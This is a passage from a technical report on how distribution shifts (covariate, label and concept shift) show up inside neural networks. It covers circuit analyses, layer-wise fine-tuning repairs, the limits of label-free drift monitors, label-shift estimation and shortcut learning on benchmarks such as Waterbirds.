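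where M is the model and L its error on a problem. To compare two subtasks s and s′, Sun ranks the edges by importance in each and calculates the rank correlation K between the two lists. The subtasks are α-equivalent if K is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable if the average correlation between randomly drawn subtasks exceeds ε, however one divides the task within a chosen collection of divisions 𝒫:

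inf over S in 𝒫 of E over s, s′ from S of K(c_s, c_s′) > ε

Sun applied this to addition in Google's small model Gemma-2-2b, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each operand. At a threshold of α = 0.4, all 64 form a single family. At 0.6 they split into about five, and as α approaches 1 every subtask becomes its own family. The number of mechanisms therefore depends on the threshold, which gives a numerical example of Filan's objection that almost anything counts as the same under a general enough description.

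At α = 0.6, sums with a longer first number fall into a different family from sums with a longer second number. Swapping the numbers cannot change the total, but in some cases it changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 per cent. A similar failure occurred in Microsoft's phi-1.5 on logical expressions built only from "true", "false" and "not". Adding parentheses did not change the value of these expressions, but it changed the soft circuit and reduced performance by 40 per cent.

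Parentheses can alter the correct answer in expressions that combine "not" with "and", so a competent model ought to process expressions with and without them differently. A changed circuit is therefore not always a fault. Phi-1.5's circuit also changed on these expressions, while its performance stayed fairly stable. Sun accepts that two different soft circuits might carry out the same algorithm, but counts the duplication against the model, arguing that simpler models should generalize better.

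### The same judgement in two answer formats

Developers often use language models to grade text, and the grade can depend on how they ask for it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma-3-12B, which rated the similarity of two matching sentences at 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The correct output changes from a number to a word, so this is not pure covariate shift. But the sentences being judged stay the same, so we can ask whether the computation that judges them does too.

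The researchers traced circuits for both formats in five models and found a mix of the three possibilities. Components in the middle and later layers appeared in both circuits, while others near the output appeared in only one. For grammaticality judgements in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads analysed were in both circuits, 9 were only in the circuit for ratings, and 5 were only in the circuit for yes-or-no answers.

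To test whether the shared components carry the judgement, Feldhus and colleagues recorded their activations on a prompt that deserved the top rating and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally receive a "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this turned the answer positive in at least 99 per cent of cases on entailment, sentence similarity and preference tasks. Gemma-3-27B switched in 97 per cent of cases on similarity but in fewer than 1 per cent on entailment, and Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded 25 per cent on any task. They attribute the failures to the format-specific components, because smaller, targeted changes to the shared components still changed the output. They acknowledge that the shared components might instead represent the judgement differently in each format in these cases. The evidence that the formats share one judgement is therefore much stronger for Qwen2.5-7B than for the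 other two models.

Rewording the instructions had little effect on the circuits. Those traced on paraphrased prompts overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the overlap noticeably. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a comparable result for two styles of prompting. On average, the two styles shared 73 per cent of the attention heads specific to each task, and these heads produced the same outputs in both.

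### Photographs, cartoons and sketches

Changes of visual style are a standard example of covariate shift. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, used PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They extracted one circuit per class and style, and scored the similarity of any two circuits from 0 to 1. Their Circuit Alignment Score is

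average similarity of same-class circuits across styles − average similarity of different-class circuits across styles

The score can fall in two ways. In circuit drift, the circuit for "dog" in photographs no longer resembles the circuit for "dog" in cartoons. In circuit entanglement, the circuits for "dog" and "horse" become alike.

The researchers trained 48 combinations of network design and training method on three styles, scored how steady each network's circuits were across those three, and then measured its accuracy on the fourth. The rank correlation between score and accuracy was 0.88, so networks with steadier circuits across the familiar styles tended to be more accurate on the unfamiliar one. The size of the change in activations between the training styles and the new one predicted accuracy poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.27.

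These correlations compare whole networks, so they do not show that a given network is wrong on the images where its circuit drifts. Banerjee and colleagues also blended painting and photographic styles in varying proportions, and the score fell steadily as the share of painting style decreased. But they trained a separate network for each blend, so the decline does not show what happens inside one network with fixed weights.

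They also argue that perfect accuracy in every style would require preserved circuits, but that two networks can compute the same function when only one has preserved circuits. These claims conflict unless every such pair makes errors in at least one style.

Some apparent drift in circuits may come from the method used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) compares circuits for ImageNet classes with circuits found separately on altered versions of the same classes. The circuits generally overlapped more when the search left out components whose selection was unstable. This suggests that a stable core exists, but the procedure makes that result more likely because it removes the components most sensitive to the shift.

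### Overlap between unrelated tasks

High overlap is informative only if circuits for different tasks overlap less. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether they do, using six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and school science questions, in five language models. The paper built circuits from whole components and, separately, from individual MLP neurons.

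At the level of components, circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. In the two Gemma-2 models the values ran from 0.62 to 1, and the circuits for logical expressions and for indirect objects were identical. To see whether a circuit matters especially to its own task, Li and Subramani disabled it and compared the damage with that from disabling the other tasks' circuits:

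specificity gap for task A = drop in accuracy on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

The average gap was 0.7 percentage points for components and 29.4 for neurons. For example, disabling the component circuit for science questions harmed addition about as much as disabling the component circuit for addition. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker. Components like these may be necessary for almost any task.

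Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific to a task but vary widely between its examples. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one example. A detector that checked for the same neurons every time would therefore flag most ordinary inputs as unusual. Circuits also depend on the attribution method. Two standard methods applied to the same task produced component circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, whereas one of those methods gave an overlap of 0.56 between different tasks.

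These findings make the earlier overlaps in attention heads weaker evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani recount that researchers had interpreted a 78 per cent overlap in GPT-2 Medium, between the heads used for the indirect-object task and those used for a task about coloured objects, as a sign of a shared algorithm. Without a comparison with unrelated tasks, we cannot tell from that figure whether the two tasks share an algorithm or just use the same general-purpose components. The same applies to the complete overlap in heads that Nainani and colleagues found. Their stronger evidence comes from examining what individual heads attend to and tracing how the extra name reached those heads.

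Any two grading circuits in Gemma-3-12B shared about half or more of their components, but Li and Subramani's results suggest that circuits for unrelated tasks would overlap at least as much. As a control, Feldhus and colleagues compared disabling the shared components with disabling an equal number of random ones. In four of their five models, disabling the shared components made judgement collapse but generally harmed factual knowledge less than disabling random ones did. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79 to 18 per cent with the shared components disabled and to 56 per cent with random ones disabled.

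The overlap of 0.145 for arithmetic is probably better evidence of shared arithmetic computation than a much higher overlap between whole components would be. It is lower than 0.56, but it counts neurons, and the neuron circuits of unrelated tasks barely overlap.

### Evidence from repairs

We can also judge how much of a computation survives a shift by how little of the model must change to restore accuracy. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained image classifiers one block of layers at a time on a small set of labelled examples from the new distribution, keeping all other weights fixed.

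| Test | What changes | Accuracy before | All layers retrained | Best block retrained | Location of best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| ImageNet-C | The same | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Living-17 | Subgroups within each class | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| Entity-30 | The same | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
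| CIFAR-Flip | Class labels reversed | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last |
| Waterbirds | A feature stops predicting the label | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last |
| CelebA | The same | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last |

In all seven tests, retraining one well-chosen block worked better than retraining the whole network. On medical images from different hospitals, which differ in lighting, retraining only the earliest layer of a larger network gave 95.6 per cent accuracy, while retraining all layers gave 92.3 per cent.

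Lee and colleagues call the last three tests "output-level" shifts, but by this report's definitions only the test with reversed labels is a concept shift. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a correlation breaks but the correct label for a given picture stays the same, so they are covariate shifts. Covariate shifts therefore appear in all three groups, and the best block to repair ranges from the first to the last.

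Two propositions explain part of the pattern. They concern a network with two layers,

f(x) = vᵀ φ(Bx)

where B holds the weights of the first layer, v those of the last, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network starts with no error on the training distribution.

The first proposition covers corrupted inputs. Suppose every new input is x_te = A·x_tr for some invertible matrix A, while the correct output stays the same. Blurring and dimming are examples. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ repairs the network completely, because

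BA⁻¹ x_te = BA⁻¹A x_tr = B x_tr

and everything after the first layer proceeds exactly as before. Changing v may not be enough. Suppose each input consists of two unrelated numbers, the network reads only the first, and the corruption swaps them. The first layer now passes on the wrong number, and no choice of v can recover the right one.

The second proposition covers the case where the inputs stay the same and every correct output is multiplied by t. Replacing v with tv removes the error, but changing only B may not. For example, if all the weights in v are positive, the output can never be negative, so no choice of B can produce the right answers when t = −1.

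A further theorem shows that retraining everything can do worse when there are few new examples. For some shifts, retraining only the first layer of a two-layer network removes the error, while retraining both layers never does. The extra changes to the last layer fit the small sample but spoil what the network had learned about other inputs. The advantage of retraining a single block therefore depends partly on having little data. On corrupted images, this advantage shrank as Lee and colleagues supplied more examples.

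### Later tests of where to repair

Later work supports the idea that small repairs can suffice, but gives less support for a fixed link between the kind of shift and the depth of the repair. *Model editing for distribution shifts in uranium oxide morphological analysis* (2024) applied single-layer retraining to microscope images that differed in detector or in the age of the material. The repairs for ageing also worked on material at earlier ages than those used in the retraining. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) instead retrains only the normalization layers, which rescale activations throughout the network, so the repair has no single depth. It finds that the size of the adjustment to these layers follows the size of the shift in the data.

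*How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) examines networks that approximate solutions to physical equations. To adapt a network to shapes that differed from those in training, the researchers froze all its original weights and added small modules that increased the parameter count by 5 per cent. The error was 0.0412, close to the 0.0387 from retraining the whole network. The original features evidently remained useful for the new shapes, although they needed some additional processing.

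The most direct challenge concerns methods for choosing which layers to repair. Lee and colleagues found that favouring layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights matched or beat retraining every layer. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) tested a related diagnostic on a classifier's mistakes by retraining all 35 combinations of three layer groups out of seven. The combination that the diagnostic recommended did not stand out from the others, although retraining the layers it ranked lowest added a net 13 to 20 errors. The paper withdraws its earlier claim that the diagnostic identifies which layers to repair.

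### What the location of a repair can establish

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one part of a network, then compared the effect of retraining different parts. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5 per cent, while retraining the last layer reached only 33.7 per cent. When the noise was in the last layer, retraining that layer gave 91.8 per cent, but retraining the block before it gave 92.0 per cent, so a successful repair in one place does not prove that the fault was there.

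In the two-layer network, if a camera halves the brightness of every picture, doubling either B or v corrects the output, because φ only removes negative values and leaves the rest unchanged. The same holds for the second proposition whenever t is positive. The location of a repair is informative only when repairs elsewhere fail, as they do when the two inputs are swapped.

When repairing early layers succeeds and repairing later ones fails, this is good evidence that the later layers still hold a procedure that works once it receives suitable features. That evidence concerns the repaired network, which has different weights. The unrepaired classifier was right on only 52.6 per cent of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and the repair's success does not show how that classifier reached its answers.

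Needing a repair also does not imply that the mechanism has changed. In the swapped-input example, the unrepaired network still reads the first number, applies φ and multiplies by v, using the same components as in training. Its answer is wrong because the first number is no longer the relevant one.

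## What shows inside the model when labels change in frequency or meaning?

Inverting the labels in the cow-and-camel model left its internal states unchanged. The same holds for any fixed model under pure concept shift, so a monitor without labels cannot detect the shift, even with access to the whole model. Label shift does change the activations, but only by making familiar patterns more or less frequent. Both results require that the weights stay fixed and that the input doesn't contain the labelling rule, though a language model's prompt can contain it.

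### Why pure concept shift is undetectable without labels

Let Z = T(X) be everything that a monitor could record inside the model: all the activations, the output, the confidence, and any attribution scores computed from the weights and a fixed trusted set. The data-processing inequality then gives

TV( P_te(Z), P_tr(Z) ) ≤ TV( P_te(X), P_tr(X) ) = 0

Pure concept shift leaves P(X) unchanged, so the distance between the input distributions is zero. The recorded activations don't depend on the labels, so their distribution stays the same however much the labels change.

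Collecting more data does not help. If inputs arrive independently, a month of recordings also has the same distribution before and after the shift. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary months will raise an alarm in 5 per cent of months after the shift, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this case on 1.37 million consumer loans from 11 years of lending. Four monitors tracked the input features, the model's scores, its confidence and the entropy of its predictions. When Solozobov altered the features, the population stability index, which compares two histograms, rose by up to 1.84. A common rule of thumb treats a value above 0.2 as drift. When only the labels changed, no monitor's reading changed in any time window. This result was guaranteed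 because none of the monitors uses labels, so the experiment tests the software more than the theory.

Solozobov also suggests that disagreement between several models can reveal concept shift. Disagreement between fixed models cannot reveal pure concept shift, because it depends only on the input X. It can help if one of the models has learned from newer labels.

Real concept shifts often come with some change in the inputs. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that label-free detectors rely on the two happening together, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise limits such detection to drift that involves the inputs. An alarm therefore shows that the inputs changed but cannot establish that the labelling did. Solozobov altered the loan features in the same way with and without altered labels, so a label-free monitor must give identical readings in both cases.

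### What new labels can reveal

A few labels may be enough to detect a large concept shift. The cow-and-camel model is wrong on 5 per cent of its training data, so the chance of three errors in a row is 1 in 8,000. After the labels are inverted, that chance rises to 86 per cent. Subtler shifts take more labels to detect, and the labels may arrive late. Solozobov gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud, while disputes and investigations are completed, and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

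Developers can get labels sooner by paying people to label a sample, and *Time to Retrain?* proposes a detector that needs labels for only some of the data. *WATCH* (2025) describes a test that runs continuously after deployment and converts each new observation into a p-value, a measure of how unusual the observation is. The test uses these p-values to place imaginary bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. If the winnings grow large, either the labelling has changed or the inputs have changed more than the test allows for.

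Once labels from the new setting are available, it is also possible to ask which input features changed their meaning. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the original model h fixed and learn a small correction to it:

g(E_te[Y | X]) = h(X) + φ(X)ᵀδ

Here g puts the expected label on the same scale as the model's score, φ(X) lists the input features, and δ gives each feature a correction. The method, SGShift, chooses δ to minimise

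average error on the new labels + λ · (sum of the absolute values of δ)

The penalty λ pushes most corrections to exactly zero, and the features with non-zero corrections are the explanation. Under standard statistical conditions, if *a* of the *K* corrections are truly non-zero and there are *n* new labelled examples, the squared error in δ is roughly proportional to *a*·log(*K*)/*n*. Adding irrelevant features therefore increases the error only slightly.

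A correction might also reflect a mistake that the model was already making before the shift. One version of SGShift accounts for such mistakes by fitting a second correction that the old and new data share. Another version adds a synthetic "knockoff" of each feature, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. This version selects a real feature only if it is more useful than its knockoff.

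Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on three medical datasets in which they had changed the effect of known features. When few features had changed, the knockoff version separated them from unchanged features with an average AUROC between 0.86 and 0.99, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the best earlier method on each dataset. On one dataset, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the knockoff version found over half of the changed features from 100 new labelled examples and over 85 per cent from 500.

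SGShift was also tested on natural shifts. For predicting COVID-19 hospitalisation before and after the Omicron variant, the top-ranked feature was respiratory failure, with a negative correction. This fits clinical reports that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. A model that predicted lupus from gene activity had an AUROC of 1.0 on Europeans and 0.84 on Asians, and SGShift selected six genes to account for the difference. But the European sample had only 149 people for 1,000 genes, so overfitting could explain part of the drop.

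These explanations concern the data-generating mechanism. SGShift never changes h, so the original model processes a patient with respiratory failure just as it did before Omicron. δ measures how far that processing now departs from the new labels. "Explanation shift" compares a model's attributions on old and new inputs without using new labels, so it cannot detect a pure concept shift.

### Label shift as a change of mixture

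Since label shift leaves P(X|Y) fixed and Z is computed from X, P(Z|Y) stays fixed too:

P_te(Z) = Σ_y P_te(y) · P_tr(Z|y)

The new distribution of activations is a mixture of the old class distributions, weighted by the new class frequencies. When cows became rare, the toy model answered "yes" 14 per cent of the time because 0.1 × 0.95 (cows on pasture) + 0.9 × 0.05 (camels on pasture) = 0.14.

This limits how badly a detector's false-alarm rate can deteriorate. Suppose class y makes up a share p_y of the trusted data and q_y of the new data, and the detector flags a share a_y of normal inputs from that class. Then

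old rate = Σ_y p_y a_y

new rate = Σ_y q_y a_y = Σ_y (q_y / p_y) · p_y a_y ≤ max_y (q_y / p_y) · old rate

The false-alarm rate can therefore grow by at most the largest ratio of new to old class frequency. If a class rises from 10 to 90 per cent, that ratio is 9, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can rise to at most 9 per cent. It reaches 9 per cent if the detector flags a tenth of that class and nothing else (0.1 × 10% = 1% before the shift and 0.1 × 90% = 9% after). If all the false alarms come from the other class instead, the rate falls to 0.11 per cent.

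When one class is much more common than another, the average trusted activation mostly reflects the common class, so a detector that measures distance from that average may treat members of the rare class as outliers. Class imbalance is a practical concern in SciQ and Population, two question sets on which researchers have tested activation-based detectors.

The same argument applies to anything the input determines, including which internal mechanism produces the answer. If a mechanism produces the answer on one in a million trusted inputs, the shift from 10 to 90 per cent can raise that to at most nine in a million. Label shift can make a rare mechanism more likely, but it cannot introduce one that had probability zero.

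The bound no longer applies when a class is missing from the trusted set, because p_y = 0 makes the ratio infinite. The old false-alarm rate doesn't show how the detector treats that class. Suppose 5 per cent of new inputs come from a missing class and the other classes keep their relative frequencies. If the detector flags all inputs from the missing class, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent becomes 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 5.95 per cent. If all new inputs come from the missing class, the rate could reach 100 per cent.

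A class can be missing from the trusted set even if the model learned it in training. For a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, a random trusted set of 1,000 patients has a 37 per cent chance of including no cases. The model may recognise the disease in an ordinary way that the defender has never recorded. If the class was also absent from training, its arrival is semantic shift. Hodge and colleagues illustrate "label shift" with a newly added class, so the bound would not cover their example.

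### Estimating the new class frequencies

The bound requires the new class frequencies, which a defender can estimate without new labels under label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a classifier that reads chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1 per cent of patients have pneumonia, and for months it predicts pneumonia at about that rate. In January, the rate of positive predictions jumps to 5 per cent.

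Their method, black-box shift estimation, starts from the fact that the prediction ŷ depends on the true class only through the image. Under label shift, each class therefore produces the same mix of right and wrong predictions as before, and

P_te(ŷ) = Σ_y P_tr(ŷ|y) · P_te(y)

The left side comes from counting the new predictions, and P_tr(ŷ|y) comes from old labelled data. Only the class frequencies are unknown. Suppose the classifier detects 60 per cent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.04 per cent of other patients, which together give the original 0.1 per cent of positive predictions. If q is the new share of patients with pneumonia,

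0.05 = 0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q)

so q is about 8.3 per cent. The classifier's own count of 5 per cent is too low because it misses many cases.

With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations. Let C_ij be the share of old examples with prediction i and true class j, and let m_i be the share of new predictions that are i. Then w = C⁻¹m gives the ratios q_j/p_j, and the largest of them is the factor in the false-alarm bound. A defender who also knows the rate a_y at which the detector flags each trusted class y can calculate the expected false-alarm rate as Σ_y q_y a_y.

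The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix C is invertible. With two classes, this means the classifier must predict pneumonia at different rates for patients with and without it. Every class in the new data must also occur in the old data, as the false-alarm bound requires too. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the estimates converge to the true values as both samples grow.

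The main weakness of this method is that it assumes label shift. If a faulty scanner made healthy lungs look cloudy, positive predictions could also rise to 5 per cent, and the equation would still give 8.3 per cent pneumonia, even if the disease had become no more common.

Lipton and colleagues credit a 1966 epidemiology paper with an early form of this idea. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes the approach as state of the art, along with a maximum-likelihood method. That method repeatedly adjusts each input's class probabilities using the current estimate of the class frequencies, then averages those probabilities to get a new estimate.

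### When the labelling rule is in the prompt

A language model's input, X, is the whole prompt. If the prompt includes instructions or examples that define the labels, a new labelling rule changes X, and the proof of undetectability no longer applies. Suppose a prompt gives examples in which favourable film reviews are labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". This changes the correct label for a given review but not for a given prompt, because the swapped labels were always correct for prompts containing these examples. Moving from ordinary prompts to these is therefore covariate shift by the definitions used here.

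Whether models follow examples with swapped labels depends partly on their size. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that swapping the labels lowered accuracy on the original labels for large models in many families, but not for small ones. On one task, about subjective and objective sentences, even small models followed the swap. Later work found some ability in small models too. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested learned swapped labels from examples. These included state-space models, which process text without attention.

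Krishna Kumar (2025) argues in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn swapped labels from examples in the prompt. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its swapped version, and no answer can match both. The paper's accuracy figures are more informative. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified 92.5 per cent of film-review sentences correctly when given eight correctly labelled examples. When the labels in the examples were swapped, it gave the original label 47.4 per cent of the time and the swapped label 52.6 per cent, so it followed neither labelling reliably.

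Labels with no prior meaning are easier to reassign. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) gave four commercial vision-language models an arbitrary labelling of images in four classes. With eight examples, the models reached 50 to 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the internal computation. It studies prompts with up to twelve labelled sentences in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the position of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety later heads attend to the labels attached to that sentence's class and copy them. The prompt works like a lookup table,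 with the class as the key and the label as the value.

To find where a change of rule takes effect, the researchers swapped two invented labels throughout a prompt, which reversed the model's preference. Replacing only the values that attention heads in layers 21 to 29 read at the label positions in the original prompt produced 86 per cent of the full swap's effect. When the rule changes, the model uses the same lookup procedure but retrieves different values.

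When the labels are real words, the model tends to use them in their normal sense as well as follow the examples. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. The examples and the word meanings favor the same label when the labels are ordinary, but different labels when they are swapped. Half the sum of the two margins therefore estimates the influence of the examples, and half the difference (ordinary minus swapped) estimates the influence of the word meanings.

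| Qwen3 model size | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, swapped labels | Influence of examples | Influence of word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the influence of the examples and the influence of word meaning cancel out. In the largest, the examples outweigh word meaning, and the model prefers the swapped label by nearly three to one on average. The influence of word meaning comes largely from outside the lookup circuit, and some heads suppress this influence. The combined effect of removing those heads one at a time grew from 1.7 in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. Four model sizes are too few to establish that the suppressing heads cause larger models to follow swapped labels.

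These results suggest that swapped labels change the contents of a shared circuit and the balance between two influences more than they switch the model to a different circuit. Comparing activations at the label positions could reveal the change, but checking only which heads are in use might miss it. Gao and Gao did not study rules stated as instructions, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters.

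*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) provides causal evidence from models with up to 34 billion parameters. It distinguishes attention heads that identify the set of possible labels from heads that match inputs to labels. When the examples had swapped labels, disabling the matching heads raised accuracy on the original labels, as expected if those heads apply the swapped labelling. Disabling the heads that identify the label set reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

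Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, used a cruder manipulation, giving all eight examples the same wrong label. In Llama-3.2-1B, the correct answer could be read from the middle layers almost 100 per cent of the time, but the final accuracy was zero. With balanced labels the final accuracy was only 49 per cent, so the upper layers often lost the correct answer even without the misleading examples. The causal evidence is clearer in Pythia-1B, where replacing the attention activations in three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels recovered 98 per cent of the lost probability of the right answer.

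### When the weights change

The proof about concept shift also assumes that T is the same function before and after the shift. If developers retrain the model on new labels, T becomes a different function T′, and T′(X) can have a different distribution from T(X) even though the inputs are the same. Comparing the new activations with old trusted recordings would then mix the effects of the update with those of any change in the data. The defender must record the trusted set's activations again with the new weights and check that the trusted inputs still count as normal.

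Some updates leave most activations unchanged. Lee and colleagues adapted a classifier to reversed labels by retraining only its last layer. The earlier layers kept their weights, so they would produce the same activations on the same pictures.

Label shift may need no retraining. If the model's probabilities are accurate for the old class frequencies, developers can multiply each one by q_y/p_y and rescale the results to add up to 1. In the earlier spam example, the factors are 0.2 for spam and 1.8 for legitimate mail, which lowers the probability of spam from 90 to 50 per cent. This correction adjusts only the network's output, so the model's activations stay the same.

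## Can a model be wrong for its usual reasons?

The cow-and-camel model labels a camel on pasture "cow" because of the background, which is also how it labels most cows correctly. In training, only one camel in twenty stands on pasture. If the animals later appear on either background at random, the model makes ten times as many mistakes, using the same computation as before.

A model can be wrong for its usual reasons when a correlation breaks, so that a feature that predicted the label in training no longer predicts it in deployment. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut and the correlation spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) defines a correlation as spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Its example is a network that tells cows from camels by the landscape.

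### One change, three kinds of shift

Random backgrounds count as covariate shift in the toy model, because the correct label for each picture is still s, the animal bit. But the model stores only Z = (b, c, t), so its accuracy depends on how well Z predicts the label:

P(Y = cow | z) = Σ P(Y = cow | x) · P(x | z), summed over the inputs x that produce state z

Covariate shift leaves the first factor alone but can change the second. Two pictures produce the state for pasture with no tint or sticker. The cow on pasture makes up 47.5 per cent of the training data and the camel on pasture 2.5 per cent. With random backgrounds, each makes up 25 per cent. The probability that this state means "cow" is therefore

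in training: 1 × 0.475/0.5 + 0 × 0.025/0.5 = 0.95

in deployment: 1 × 0.25/0.5 + 0 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.5

The same calculation works for the desert. So P(y = b), the probability that the label matches the background, falls from 0.95 to 0.5, while the distribution of Z stays the same.

| Representation | Its distribution | Its link to the label | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input X | Changes | Unchanged | Covariate shift |
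| Stored bits Z | Unchanged | Changes | Pure concept shift |
| Animal bit s | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |

The type of a shift therefore depends on which representation we apply the definitions to. Someone who sees only Z cannot detect this shift without labels, even though it is visible in X, because in Z it is a pure concept shift and the earlier proof applies.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives the general form of the sum above and shows how little a model's features may reveal about its accuracy in deployment. In its example, the inputs are points in a square, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Training points come only from the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and deployment points only from the other two. One model predicts 1 for points in the upper half, and another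 predicts 1 for points in the left half. Both are perfect in training. In deployment, the first is still perfect and the second is always wrong, yet the feature each model uses has the same distribution as in training.

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls covariate shift "fragile" and proves when it carries over to a new representation. If the new inputs stay within the range of the training data, covariate shift in X is guaranteed to carry over to Z only if Z is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in X that helps to predict the training label. The toy model's Z is not sufficient, because the full picture determines the label while Z leaves it 5 per cent uncertain. Label shift carries over to any Z computed from X, whether or not Z is sufficient.

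Some broken correlations are not covariate shifts, even in the input X. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are ill. A scan indicates the right diagnosis 80 per cent of the time, and a ward tag in the corner indicates it 95 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the scan's. If the scan looks healthy but the tag indicates illness, the patient is ill with probability 83 per cent. Once the hospital assigns tags at random, that probability falls to 20 per cent. P(Y|X) has changed because the tag no longer adds information about the diagnosis that the scan lacks.

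*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covers both cases with one definition, a representation Φ* for which P(Y|Φ*(X)) stays the same. Under covariate shift, Φ* can be the whole input. In the hospital example, Φ* is the scan without the tag.

Arjovsky and colleagues try to learn a representation whose link to the label is the same in every training environment. If pasture appears behind 80 per cent of cows in one country and 90 per cent in another, the link between background and label varies, and their method penalises a model for using it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that under covariate shift, with unlimited data, ordinary training converges on the same solution. With limited data, networks often still learn to use the background as a shortcut.

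### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the standard image benchmark for shortcuts. The images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of landbirds on land. In the test images, each type appears equally often on both, so P(y = b) falls from 0.95 to 0.5, as in the toy model.

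Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, an image network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3 per cent when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their training frequencies, but only 60.0 per cent on the worst combination. They found a similar gap in a collection of sentence pairs where words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction. A language model judged 82.5 per cent of these pairs correctly overall and 65.7 per cent in the worst group.

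Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, repeated the image experiment and gives the accuracy for each combination:

| Bird and background | Share of training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 93.6% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 57.3% |

Weighted by training frequency, these figures average 97.0 per cent. On the actual test set, with its balanced backgrounds, accuracy was 85.8 per cent.

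The toy model would score zero on the last two rows, so the trained network must also use the bird to some extent. How much it does depends on training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8 per cent, but accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7 per cent. The network then relied on the background almost as heavily as the toy model does.

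Kumar argues that the fully trained network handles typical images with a shared rule and gets the exceptions in its training data right by memorising them one by one. To test this, Kumar blurred each training image and checked whether the predicted class changed. It changed for about 70 per cent of the exceptions, but for only 7.3 per cent of landbirds on land and 3.5 per cent of waterbirds on water. On this account, the network uses memory rather than the shared rule to get a familiar exception right, and it gets a new one wrong because it applies the shared rule as usual.

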